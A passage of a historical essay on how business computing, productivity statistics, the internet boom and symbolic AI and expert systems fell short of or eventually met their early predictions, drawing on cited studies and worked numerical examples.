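John Dearden, a Harvard expert on financial controls, thought the idea itself was wrong because no common set of principles connected the different kinds of information that managers use. Systems men had done useful work in logistics by tying together ordering, production and distribution, but finance and marketing needed entirely different information. By 1969 a McKinsey consultant, Ridley Rhind, agreed that data collected for daily operations were of very little interest to top management, even in summary. If Dearden and Rhind were right, the pyramid could not work however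 good the computers became, because a board could not learn from even a perfect summary of last month's invoices whether a rival was about to build a factory.

Russell Ackoff made a related criticism in "Management Misinformation Systems" (1967), twelve years before he pronounced operations research dead. He argued that managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information. Asking them what information they wanted would not help, because a manager who did not understand a decision would play safe and ask for everything. Someone had to work out how to make the decision before anyone could say which data it required.

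Many companies got the surplus Ackoff described. They added statistical reports to their existing programs and called the result a management information system. William Zani, a Harvard business professor whom Haigh quotes, said such a system cluttered managers' desks with "costly, voluminous, and probably irrelevant printouts". Zani blamed top managers for not working out what strategic information they needed. If Ackoff was right, many of them probably could not have worked it out, because they did not understand their own decisions well enough.

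Around 1966, Klahr and Leavitt observed in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had taken over many routine jobs at lower levels, but that top managers' jobs had changed little and middle line managers "have not been swept away". Their comparison of three tasks helps to explain why. Preparing a payroll consists of known steps in a known order, so a program can replace both the clerks and much of their supervision. Scheduling a factory's production requires more judgement and coordination. Deciding whether to expand the factory is so open-ended that identifying the problem is often harder than solving it. Klahr and Leavitt still expected information systems to advance soon, and programs that imitate human judgement to follow a few years later.

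By 1968 business magazines and consultants had turned against the total system. The journalist Tom Alexander wrote in Fortune that most companies seemed to agree that computers had been "oversold—or at least overbought". But he also reported that businesses were computerising faster than ever.

### What survived

The parts of the plan that survived took very different lengths of time to arrive:

- **Payroll** came first. In the summer of 1957, half of the firms with 5,000 or more office workers in a large American survey already had at least one computer of the biggest class, and payroll was their leading administrative use.
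- **Reservations** followed in the first half of the 1960s, when American Airlines brought SABRE into service.
- **Manufacturing control and order entry**, which includes much of the work of tracking stock, spread in the mid to late 1960s, by the dating of Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*.
- **Integrated business software** became common only in the 1990s, more than thirty years after Stein's talk. Companies then installed packages that joined finance, personnel, sales and logistics, and built "data warehouses" from which managers could draw reports.

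The software of the 1990s vindicated part of the idea, mostly the lower part of the pyramid. Keeping one consistent set of records for a company turned out to be a hard engineering problem that better machines and software could solve. A model that predicts the effect of every decision for the president also requires someone to understand all the decisions.

By the late 1970s, systems men held secure, senior posts in large, stable computer departments, but they had lost the status they wanted. Executives regarded them as technicians, and by the 1990s "systems analyst" meant a senior programmer. Systems men had complained of poor returns on computers about 25 years before economists began to discuss the productivity paradox, in which heavy spending on a technology brings no matching rise in measured output per hour.

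### Whether computers removed middle managers

Almost 25 years after Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, Scott Morton and Rockart saw "little evidence" that it had come true. They were not surprised, because companies had so far used computers mainly to process paperwork faster, which they saw no reason to expect would change how a company is organised. They thought the large changes were still to come, now that personal computers, electronic mail and easier software were bringing information to managers directly. This may have been a reasonable view of the technology, but it also meant that the lack of change so far did not count against the forecast.

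A few years later the press reported the opposite. A 1988 estimate in Business Week put the loss at almost a third of American middle-management jobs, or about two million. That year the management writer Peter Drucker forecast that more than 60 percent of the middle-management workforce would disappear within a decade.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed 16 studies and found that seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Only eight of the studies looked directly at the number of managers or layers of management, and they split four to four. The other eight studied changes in authority or in the content of managers' jobs, from which Pinsonneault and Kraemer inferred a rise or fall in the number of managers.

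Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and reported in 1970 that computers had reduced the number of levels of management and centralised decisions, which supported his own forecast. A study of the American economy from 1975 to 1985 also supported it, finding that industries which invested more in information technology came to employ fewer managers and more sales workers. But a shoe manufacturer cut its clerical staff by 17 percent after installing computers, while its managerial staff grew by more than 22 percent. A study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers also found that automation went with more managers and more levels of management.

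Research on 53 state employment agencies suggested how a computer might add to middle managers' work. When automation frees junior managers from routine tasks, their superiors notice the spare time and pass down some of their own duties, and the superiors' bosses then do the same. The sociologist who described this called it a "cascade effect". Where this happens, middle managers do much more than relay messages, and computers leave them with more decisions to make.

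Pinsonneault and Kraemer found the evidence for a rise somewhat stronger but drew no firm conclusion, because researchers had rarely defined "middle manager" and many had looked at a single firm or industry. They proposed that the findings were split because the outcome depends on who controls computing and on how far the company centralises its other decisions. Top managers who control the computers use them to save salaries and to stop depending on subordinates for information, while middle managers who control them use them to enlarge their own departments. Centralisation matters because it leaves middle managers with routine work, which is easier to automate.

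| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Company centralises other decisions | Marked fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Company delegates other decisions | Small fall, perhaps only relative to other staff | Marked rise |

The New Jersey study gives this explanation some support. Authority moved outwards when the computers were in the plants or divisions and to the centre when they were at head office. But Pinsonneault and Kraemer devised their explanation to fit studies they had already read, so those studies are not an independent test of it.

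They therefore studied one company, a natural gas distributor they called Energy Inc. They chose it because its top managers controlled both computing and most other decisions, which made it a likely place to find cuts in middle management. Between 1988 and 1991 the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155 (10 percent), while total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397 (6 percent). In one case the company gave the head of operations direct access to data on gas appliance manufacturing, and two years later it laid off the appliance section's middle managers. A single company from one of the table's four cells cannot confirm the other three, but it shows that the cuts Leavitt and Whisler predicted could happen.

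Leavitt and Whisler were therefore right about the direction of change at some companies but wrong about the many where middle management grew. Even for companies that made cuts, they were wrong about the cause, because they expected the technology itself to move decisions to top managers. At Energy Inc., top managers already made the decisions. Before 1986 the company was also already running most of the programs that later helped them do without their subordinates, but it had more than 95 percent of its market and no reason to cut anyone. In 1986 the government deregulated the gas industry, competitors arrived, profits fell, and the executives began to use the programs to reduce staff. To predict the date of the cuts, someone in 1985 would have needed to foresee the deregulation, even if they knew exactly what the software could do.

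## Computers, productivity and the internet boom, 1987 to 2005

By the 1980s, American companies had been buying computers for thirty years, yet national statistics showed output per hour of work growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. This mismatch is known as the productivity paradox.

The best-known statement of the paradox comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review by the MIT economist Robert Solow (1987): "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The book, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, claimed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing. Cohen and Zysman added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He noted that productivity growth had slowed in every country, including Japan, and objected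 that no statistic could count against their claim of a revolution.

### How far productivity growth fell

Output per hour, or labour productivity, grew at roughly these rates in American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2004–2015 | 1.3% |

Output per hour doubles in about 26 years at 2.7 percent annual growth and in about 47 years at 1.5 percent. The slowdown in growth looked even steeper at the time. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gave 3.4 percent a year for 1948 to 1973 and 1.2 percent for 1979 to 1997. Statisticians have since revised the data, and in 1999 they began to count business software as an investment instead of a running cost.

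Labour productivity can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. To remove that effect, economists calculate total factor productivity, which is whatever growth remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours of work by 1 percent, and that capital receives 30 percent of income. Capital then contributes 1.2 points of the growth in output and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for total factor productivity. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David reported that this remainder fell from about 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between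 1966 and 1989.

The productivity slowdown began before most firms had many computers, so computers probably did not cause it. The puzzle was why computers had done so little to reverse it.

### Mismeasurement, small numbers and waste

One explanation is that productivity grew faster than the statistics showed. If official price indexes overstate inflation, real output is understated. But an error of constant size would lower measured growth in every period, so mismeasurement can explain a fall in growth only if the error grew. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David tried adding the whole 1.1 points to growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before, an assumption he called "extremely dubious". Growth after 1966 still came to only 1.14 percent a year,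 well below the earlier rate of 1.45 percent.

Services are harder to measure than goods, and the industries whose output is hardest to measure grew from about 50 percent of private output in 1947–69 to about 60 percent in 1969–90. That shift accounted for less than 12 percent of the productivity slowdown. David thought new products were a more promising source of error. By his rough estimate, they rose from 9 to 46 percent of the items in an average supermarket between 1975 and 1992. Statisticians are slow to add new products to their price indexes and so miss the early years, when prices fall fastest. Computers made it cheaper to launch and track such products, so they may have made their own effect on productivity harder to measure. How much this matters depends on the value of each additional product, and David suspected that later ones, such as a three-hundredth breakfast cereal, added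 less than earlier ones.

A simpler explanation is that computers were too small a share of national output and of the capital stock to matter. Triplett (1998) put this first in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, his review of the debate. Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve had calculated the contribution of computers to growth from 1987 to 1993. Hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but income from it was only 0.9 percent of national income, so it added 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software grew by 15 percent a year and its income share was 0.7 percent, which added about 0.1 points. Together they added about a quarter of a point a year. This answers Solow's remark well, but, as David objected, it does not explain the collapse of total factor productivity.

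Firms may also have wasted much of what they spent on computers. In the 1980s, cheap personal computers replaced dedicated word processors and other machines built for a single task. Office workers could now produce typeset reports and slides, which looked better but didn't make routine work much faster. Many companies used their new computers mainly as terminals for an old mainframe, and each software release added more features to learn. Replacing machines that did one job well with general-purpose ones was a mild case of overextension. David found no figures that would settle whether firms had chosen badly, since the statistics missed conveniences that customers gained, such as round-the-clock airline reservations.

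### How factories adopted electric motors

David (1990) favoured a fourth explanation, delay. *The Dynamo and the Computer* compared computers with electric power, which had also seemed to be everywhere long before it raised productivity much. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric lamps lit only about 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

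The delay came from how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the changes in detail. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

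In the 1880s, manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This let the mill use water power from a dam some distance away, but it did not change how anyone worked.

In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while another kept running. A typical plant saved 20 to 25 percent of its coal. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest savings cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

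The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. This was expensive because the motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving the same group. But manufacturers could now place machines in the order the work passed through them. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could move materials anywhere in the building, and the roof could be lighter because it no longer carried tons of metal. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from factories that had gained 20 to 30 percent in output with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were anecdotes from enthusiasts at a technical meeting, but the gain they described was many times larger than the saving on coal.

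| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Manufacturing output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, while the electric share doubled, and then by 72 percent in the next ten years. Most owners had waited because it did not pay to tear down a serviceable factory to rearrange its machines. They also needed cheap electricity from regional power companies, whose prices fell substantially only after about 1914.

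Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, stressed that mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War and that Congress then restricted it. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. Total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.2 percent a year in 1909–19 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29. In Japan it rose from 2.2 to 4.3 percent over similar years, and in Britain from 0.6 percent before the war to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. The same technology therefore came with surges of very different sizes in the three countries.

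Triplett doubted the comparison between computers and electricity because computer prices had fallen much faster. David replied with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7.0 percent for electricity from 1899 to 1948. He also thought the pace of change depended on how hard it was to rebuild everything around the new machine, rather than on how fast prices fell.

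David (1989) warned that the comparison with electricity would have many limitations if anyone took it very literally. He used it to argue that 1990 was too soon to be disappointed with computers, and he denied that it guaranteed a surge in productivity or set a date for one. Supporters of any disappointing technology can ask for another twenty years, and electricity is a case in which the wait was justified. Finding out how often that happens would also require a list of technologies that people waited for in vain.

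### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. In the standard definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology spreads across most industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by its users. In electrified factories, these inventions included new layouts and small cranes. Later writers proposed so many examples, from the waterwheel to lasers and mass production, that David and Wright worried the concept "may be getting out of hand". People also tend to apply the label after a technology has succeeded, so the record of general-purpose technologies overstates the prospects of any new candidate.

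*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models the delay between adopting a general-purpose technology and seeing gains in measured productivity. Firms that adopt such a technology have to train people, redesign procedures and write software. Accountants mostly treat this work as a running cost, although its benefits last for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms do the work and too high when they later benefit from it.

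Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to reorganise the business.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

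Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent in the first year, although everyone is working as hard and as usefully as before. By the third year the firm owns 20 units' worth of reorganisation that appears nowhere in its accounts. If this hidden capital earns 15 percent a year, it adds 3 units of output. That is an ordinary return on an investment, and the firm's true productivity has not changed, but a statistician who sees 100 workers making 103 units will conclude that productivity has risen 3 percent since the start. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a J. If the reorganisation were a great success, true productivity would rise too, but the measured figure would still exaggerate the gain.

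The value of hidden capital can't be observed directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If companies with an extra $10 million of computers are typically worth an extra $30 million on the stock market, they attribute the other $20 million to hidden capital such as training and procedures. This assumes that investors value companies correctly, which is a strong assumption for a period that includes the dot-com bubble.

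### The revival after 1995

In the second half of the 1990s, computers finally appeared in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that labour productivity growth had risen from 1.53 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.57 percent in 1996–99. They credited about two-thirds of the rise of roughly one point to the use of information technology and the production of computers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001) published a breakdown based on their work:

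| Source of the rise | Points per year |
|---|---|
| More information technology in use | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of information technology | 0.37 |
| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.04 |

The first two rows add up to nearly four-fifths of the total. That is more than Oliner and Sichel's headline figure, but computers account for most of the rise by either measure. Using the same method, they had earlier found only a modest effect through the early 1990s, which supports the view that there had been too few computers to matter. Computer prices fell by about 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, and companies bought far more of them.

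Growth accountants, however, calculate a computer's contribution by assuming that it earns a normal return, not by observing what it adds. If a company bought a thousand computers and never unpacked them, the calculation would still credit them with the usual contribution and record the waste as lower efficiency elsewhere. The 0.45 in the table is therefore an estimate of what the new equipment would have added if it had earned a normal return.

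Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. In 2000 he argued that part of the revival in productivity growth came from an overheated economy, and most of the rest from factories that made computers and other durable goods. On this view, the many firms that only used computers had gained little. Later evidence went against his claim about overheating, as labour productivity grew by about 4 percent in 2002 despite the 2001 recession.

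Gordon later argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the gain was real but brief. By his figures, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, as electricity and the internal combustion engine spread through the economy. It grew by 1.0 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.4 percent a year in the following decade. Offices had replaced paper with screens and shops had installed scanners, but these were one-time changes.

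The J-curve may explain part of the slowdown after 2004, since firms may have kept investing in things that statisticians do not count. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, productivity adjusted for this hidden capital was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by about 0.3 percent a year. Labour productivity growth had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, so the adjustment could explain at most a fifth of the slowdown. The true share is smaller, because the gap was already widening before 2004. On the evidence up to 2017, Gordon was right that the revival ended, but computers could still bring another. The J-curve paper was mainly about artificial intelligence, whose effect on the figures was still small.

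### The internet and telecom crash

Investors in the late 1990s had to judge the internet while it was still new, and they bid up the shares of almost any company connected with it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at a peak of 5,049 on 10 March 2000. It closed at 1,114 on 9 October 2002, down 78 percent, and did not regain its peak until 2015.

Many of the companies that failed had tried kinds of business that later succeeded. Webvan sold groceries online and delivered them from automated warehouses, and went bankrupt in July 2001. Each warehouse needed a very large number of orders to cover its costs, and Webvan built them before it had enough customers. Amazon survived, but its shares lost more than 90 percent of their value in the crash.

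The telecommunications companies lost far more money than the grocers. They borrowed heavily to lay tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, partly because of a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, did much to spread the claim, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996. But Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied network traffic at AT&T and then the University of Minnesota, estimated that from 1997 it roughly doubled each year.

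Traffic that doubles every year is growing very fast, but over two years it grows fourfold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 158-fold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By 2002, common estimates held that carriers were using less than 5 percent of the long-distance fibre in the United States. That figure somewhat overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to lay spare strands while it is open. But several companies had dug trenches along the same routes, and the price of capacity on those routes collapsed.

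Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July, listing more than $100 billion in assets, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Fraud contributed to WorldCom's failure, but its managers had falsified the accounts to hide a decline caused by falling prices.

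Internet use kept growing every year. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks rose fourfold during the worst of the crash, from 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to between 80,000 and 140,000 at the end of 2002. Online retail sales in the United States grew from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002 and more than $90 billion in 2005. Customers continued to benefit from what investors had paid for, as they had with the railways after 1873.

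The new owners of bankrupt telecom companies could charge low prices and still earn a return, because they did not have to repay the original lenders and fibre lasts for decades. Two Asian companies agreed to buy a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what its network had cost to build. WorldCom's old shareholders received nothing when it left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI. The telephone company Verizon agreed to buy MCI the following year.

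## Symbolic AI and expert systems, 1956 to the 1990s

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) promised machines that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas telecom investors paid for fibre that worked but misjudged how fast demand would grow. The field of AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Many of its researchers worked on what people now call symbolic AI, in which a program stores knowledge as words, rules or logical statements and draws conclusions from them step by step.

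### Simon and Newell's predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell told an audience of operations researchers that their profession had barely touched the decisions executives find hardest. Linear programming needs a numerical goal, but an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is "searching for words, not numbers". Simon and Newell (1958) claimed in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that computers would soon handle such problems too, and made four predictions for the next ten years.

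| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an old open question in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, though by the 1990s David Cope's programs wrote imitations of Bach that fooled some listeners |
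| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Many psychologists adopted computer models, but most theories never took this form |

The predictions about chess and mathematics took about forty years to come true instead of ten, and the second is open to dispute. A mailing-list post from the time, *breakthrough in AI*, placed the Robbins problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic, so a critic could deny that the theorem was important. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but a sponsor who had budgeted for ten years would have run out of money about thirty years before the results arrived.

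The programs of 1957 were modest. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the examples that Simon and Newell gave. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and another played a fair game of checkers. Their own Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, found proofs in elementary logic. Simon and Newell warned that successful examples were "still very few", but also announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them.

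### Why search fails on larger problems

The Logic Theorist started with a statement to prove and searched for chains of logical steps that might connect it to known axioms. It proved a few dozen simple theorems, but according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, its searches rapidly became far too slow. Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, looked for actions that would reduce the difference between its current state and the goal. It shaped AI research for almost a decade, but it worked mainly on puzzles.

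If a problem has *n* choices at each step and the solution takes *r* steps, there are *n* to the power *r* paths to examine. A puzzle with two choices at each of ten steps has 1,024 paths, which even an early computer could check. A typical chess position has roughly 30 legal moves. The table gives the number of possible move sequences and the time a computer would need to check them at a million per second.

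| Moves ahead, counting both players | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each move. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Because of it, solving a small problem in seconds was little evidence that a program could solve one twice as long.

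Programmers limited the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding where to look. A chess program that considers only the three most promising moves in each position must check 59,049 sequences to look ten moves ahead, though it may overlook the best move. Simon's chess programs were highly selective in this way, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, while more powerful programs made up for their lack of chess knowledge with computing power. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon's best-known prediction therefore came true largely through the brute-force search he had tried to avoid.

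### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council had received many funding applications for AI research and was under pressure from Edinburgh to buy an expensive American computer. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance and that he spent 39 working days on the task. Agar attributes Lighthill's criticisms of AI research largely to his lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems.

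The council published the survey and four scientists' replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of research that automated particular tasks and of computer models of the brain. He condemned the work between these two areas, which he labelled "building robots" and which included general problem solving and programs that understood language. He thought it had produced little of use to either of the other two areas.

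Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He argued that programs succeeded only when programmers put in a large amount of detailed human knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. Speech programs that learned from more and more speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits, and chess programs played at the level of county club players. He admired Terry Winograd's program for conversing about imaginary coloured blocks, but noted that even this tiny world needed a large computer and that a wider one would bring back the explosion. At the time, respected scientists were writing to him about machines that would exceed human intelligence by 2000.

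The replies disagreed with Lighthill to very different degrees:

- Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that the condemned work was basic research into how intelligence is possible, and that the other two kinds depended on its ideas. It would have been remarkable, he wrote, if a handful of scientists had matched human intelligence in 25 years. But he also thought most British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories, and advised against spending a large sum at once.
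- Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities.
- Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought the main value of AI was scientific, because a psychological theory written as a program has to be precise enough to run.
- Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work on machine intelligence, complained for years afterwards that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily.

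John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as a triumph of ordinary engineering. McCarthy answered that it relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. He defended the research well, but in doing so conceded how far its methods were from handling such a landing. He also complained about colleagues who programmed a computer to do something new and never explained which mechanism had made it possible.

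Lighthill was right about detailed knowledge, since the commercial successes of the next decade followed DENDRAL's example. He was too pessimistic about handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach". By the 1990s, banks' machines were reading it on cheques.

The report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. Research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, so accounts that it was completely destroyed are exaggerated. Large-scale support returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which budgeted about £350 million for computing research.

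American funding also tightened. Congress had told DARPA, the US defence research agency, to fund research with a direct military purpose, and in 1974 the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec blamed exaggeration that kept growing because scientists who had promised too much in one proposal felt they could not promise less in the next.

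These cuts are the usual evidence for a first AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980. Thomas Haigh, a historian of company information systems, disputes the label. He found that membership in the main American AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The large laboratories lost funding while the field grew, so the downturn was at most in funding.

### Expert systems and XCON

An expert system has two parts, a list of if-then rules and a general program that applies them. A much simplified system for checking computer orders might have three rules:

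1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no free slot in the cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.
3. If an expansion cabinet has no power supply, add one.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. Then rule 2 applies, so it adds a cabinet, and then rule 3 applies, so it adds a power supply. The program stops when no more rules apply, with four parts instead of one. It can list the rules it used, so an engineer can check how it chose the parts. The engineer can also add a fourth rule without rewriting the program, which was a large part of the appeal of expert systems.

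If the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller, the program still adds a separate controller, a cabinet and a power supply, none of which the customer needs. Somebody has to notice the mistake and change rule 1.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, let customers choose from thousands of parts, and their orders often lacked a cable or a component. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a system for Digital, later known as XCON, that completed each order and laid out where every part should go. Digital began using it in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 percent.

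| Year | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980 | about 750 |
| 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | about 6,200 |
| 1989 | more than 10,000 |

Estimates of XCON's savings range from $40 million over six years to more than $40 million a year. They depend on guesses about what Digital would otherwise have spent fixing mistakes, for example by supplying missing parts for free, and the people who made those guesses had reason to make XCON look good. Even by the lowest estimate, XCON seems to have paid for itself.

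Digital kept changing its products, so XCON's rules had to keep changing too. In 1987 the system's developers reported that about half of the rules changed each year. With 6,200 rules, that meant about 12 changed every working day. Each change could also affect rules that someone else had written, so Digital needed a permanent staff of specialists and eventually reorganised the whole rule base to keep it manageable. XCON had good conditions for an expert system, with a narrow task, specialists who knew the answers, and a clear test of whether an order was complete. A company with fewer orders would have had most of the same upkeep but much smaller savings.

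### The boom and its collapse

By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. Software firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold tools for writing expert systems. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

Governments also invested. Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build highly parallel computers that would reason with logic and converse in ordinary language. The project spent roughly $400 million over about ten years. It produced working parallel machines and trained many researchers, but few customers wanted the computers, and ordinary processors had improved so fast that the specialized designs offered little advantage.

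American officials used the Japanese project to win money from Congress for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The review *ARPA and SCI* quotes at length from *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme. DARPA planned the programme as a pyramid in which new chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run better AI software, and the software would serve three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle management system.

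All three applications needed expert systems. Existing ones held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and a speed of 12,000 rules a second. It also wanted a single general-purpose system that could serve all three applications.

The faster computers arrived, but the general expert system did not. By 1987 DARPA was about to end its contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, and each application had to rely on software written for its own subject. Roland and Shiman describe similar trouble with the vehicle. Its vision system worked differently from day to day, and shadows, asphalt patches and dirt on the road confused it. Under pressure to meet demonstration deadlines, its builders concentrated on the abilities each demonstration required. Their obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so they could not test it in a parking lot.

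Other parts of the programme succeeded. DARPA's support helped establish parallel computing, and its chip-making service turned researchers' designs into working chips within about two months. The logistics planner DART helped move American forces for the Gulf War of 1990–91. Roland and Shiman report that it saved more than the whole programme had cost, and DARPA's director at the time claimed that it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He was not a neutral judge, and *ARPA and SCI* remarks that the claim may mostly reflect the high cost of war. DART's task was also narrow, with clear rules and goals, so one would expect such software to do well at it.

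Meanwhile, the commercial market had collapsed. In 1987 the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, fell apart within a year. Most of the specialist companies had failed by the early 1990s, and historians usually date a second AI winter from 1987. Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two senior AI researchers, had warned of one in 1984, while spending was still rising. Hanson wrote his parable about the gold diggers shortly before the collapse.

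### The method and the market

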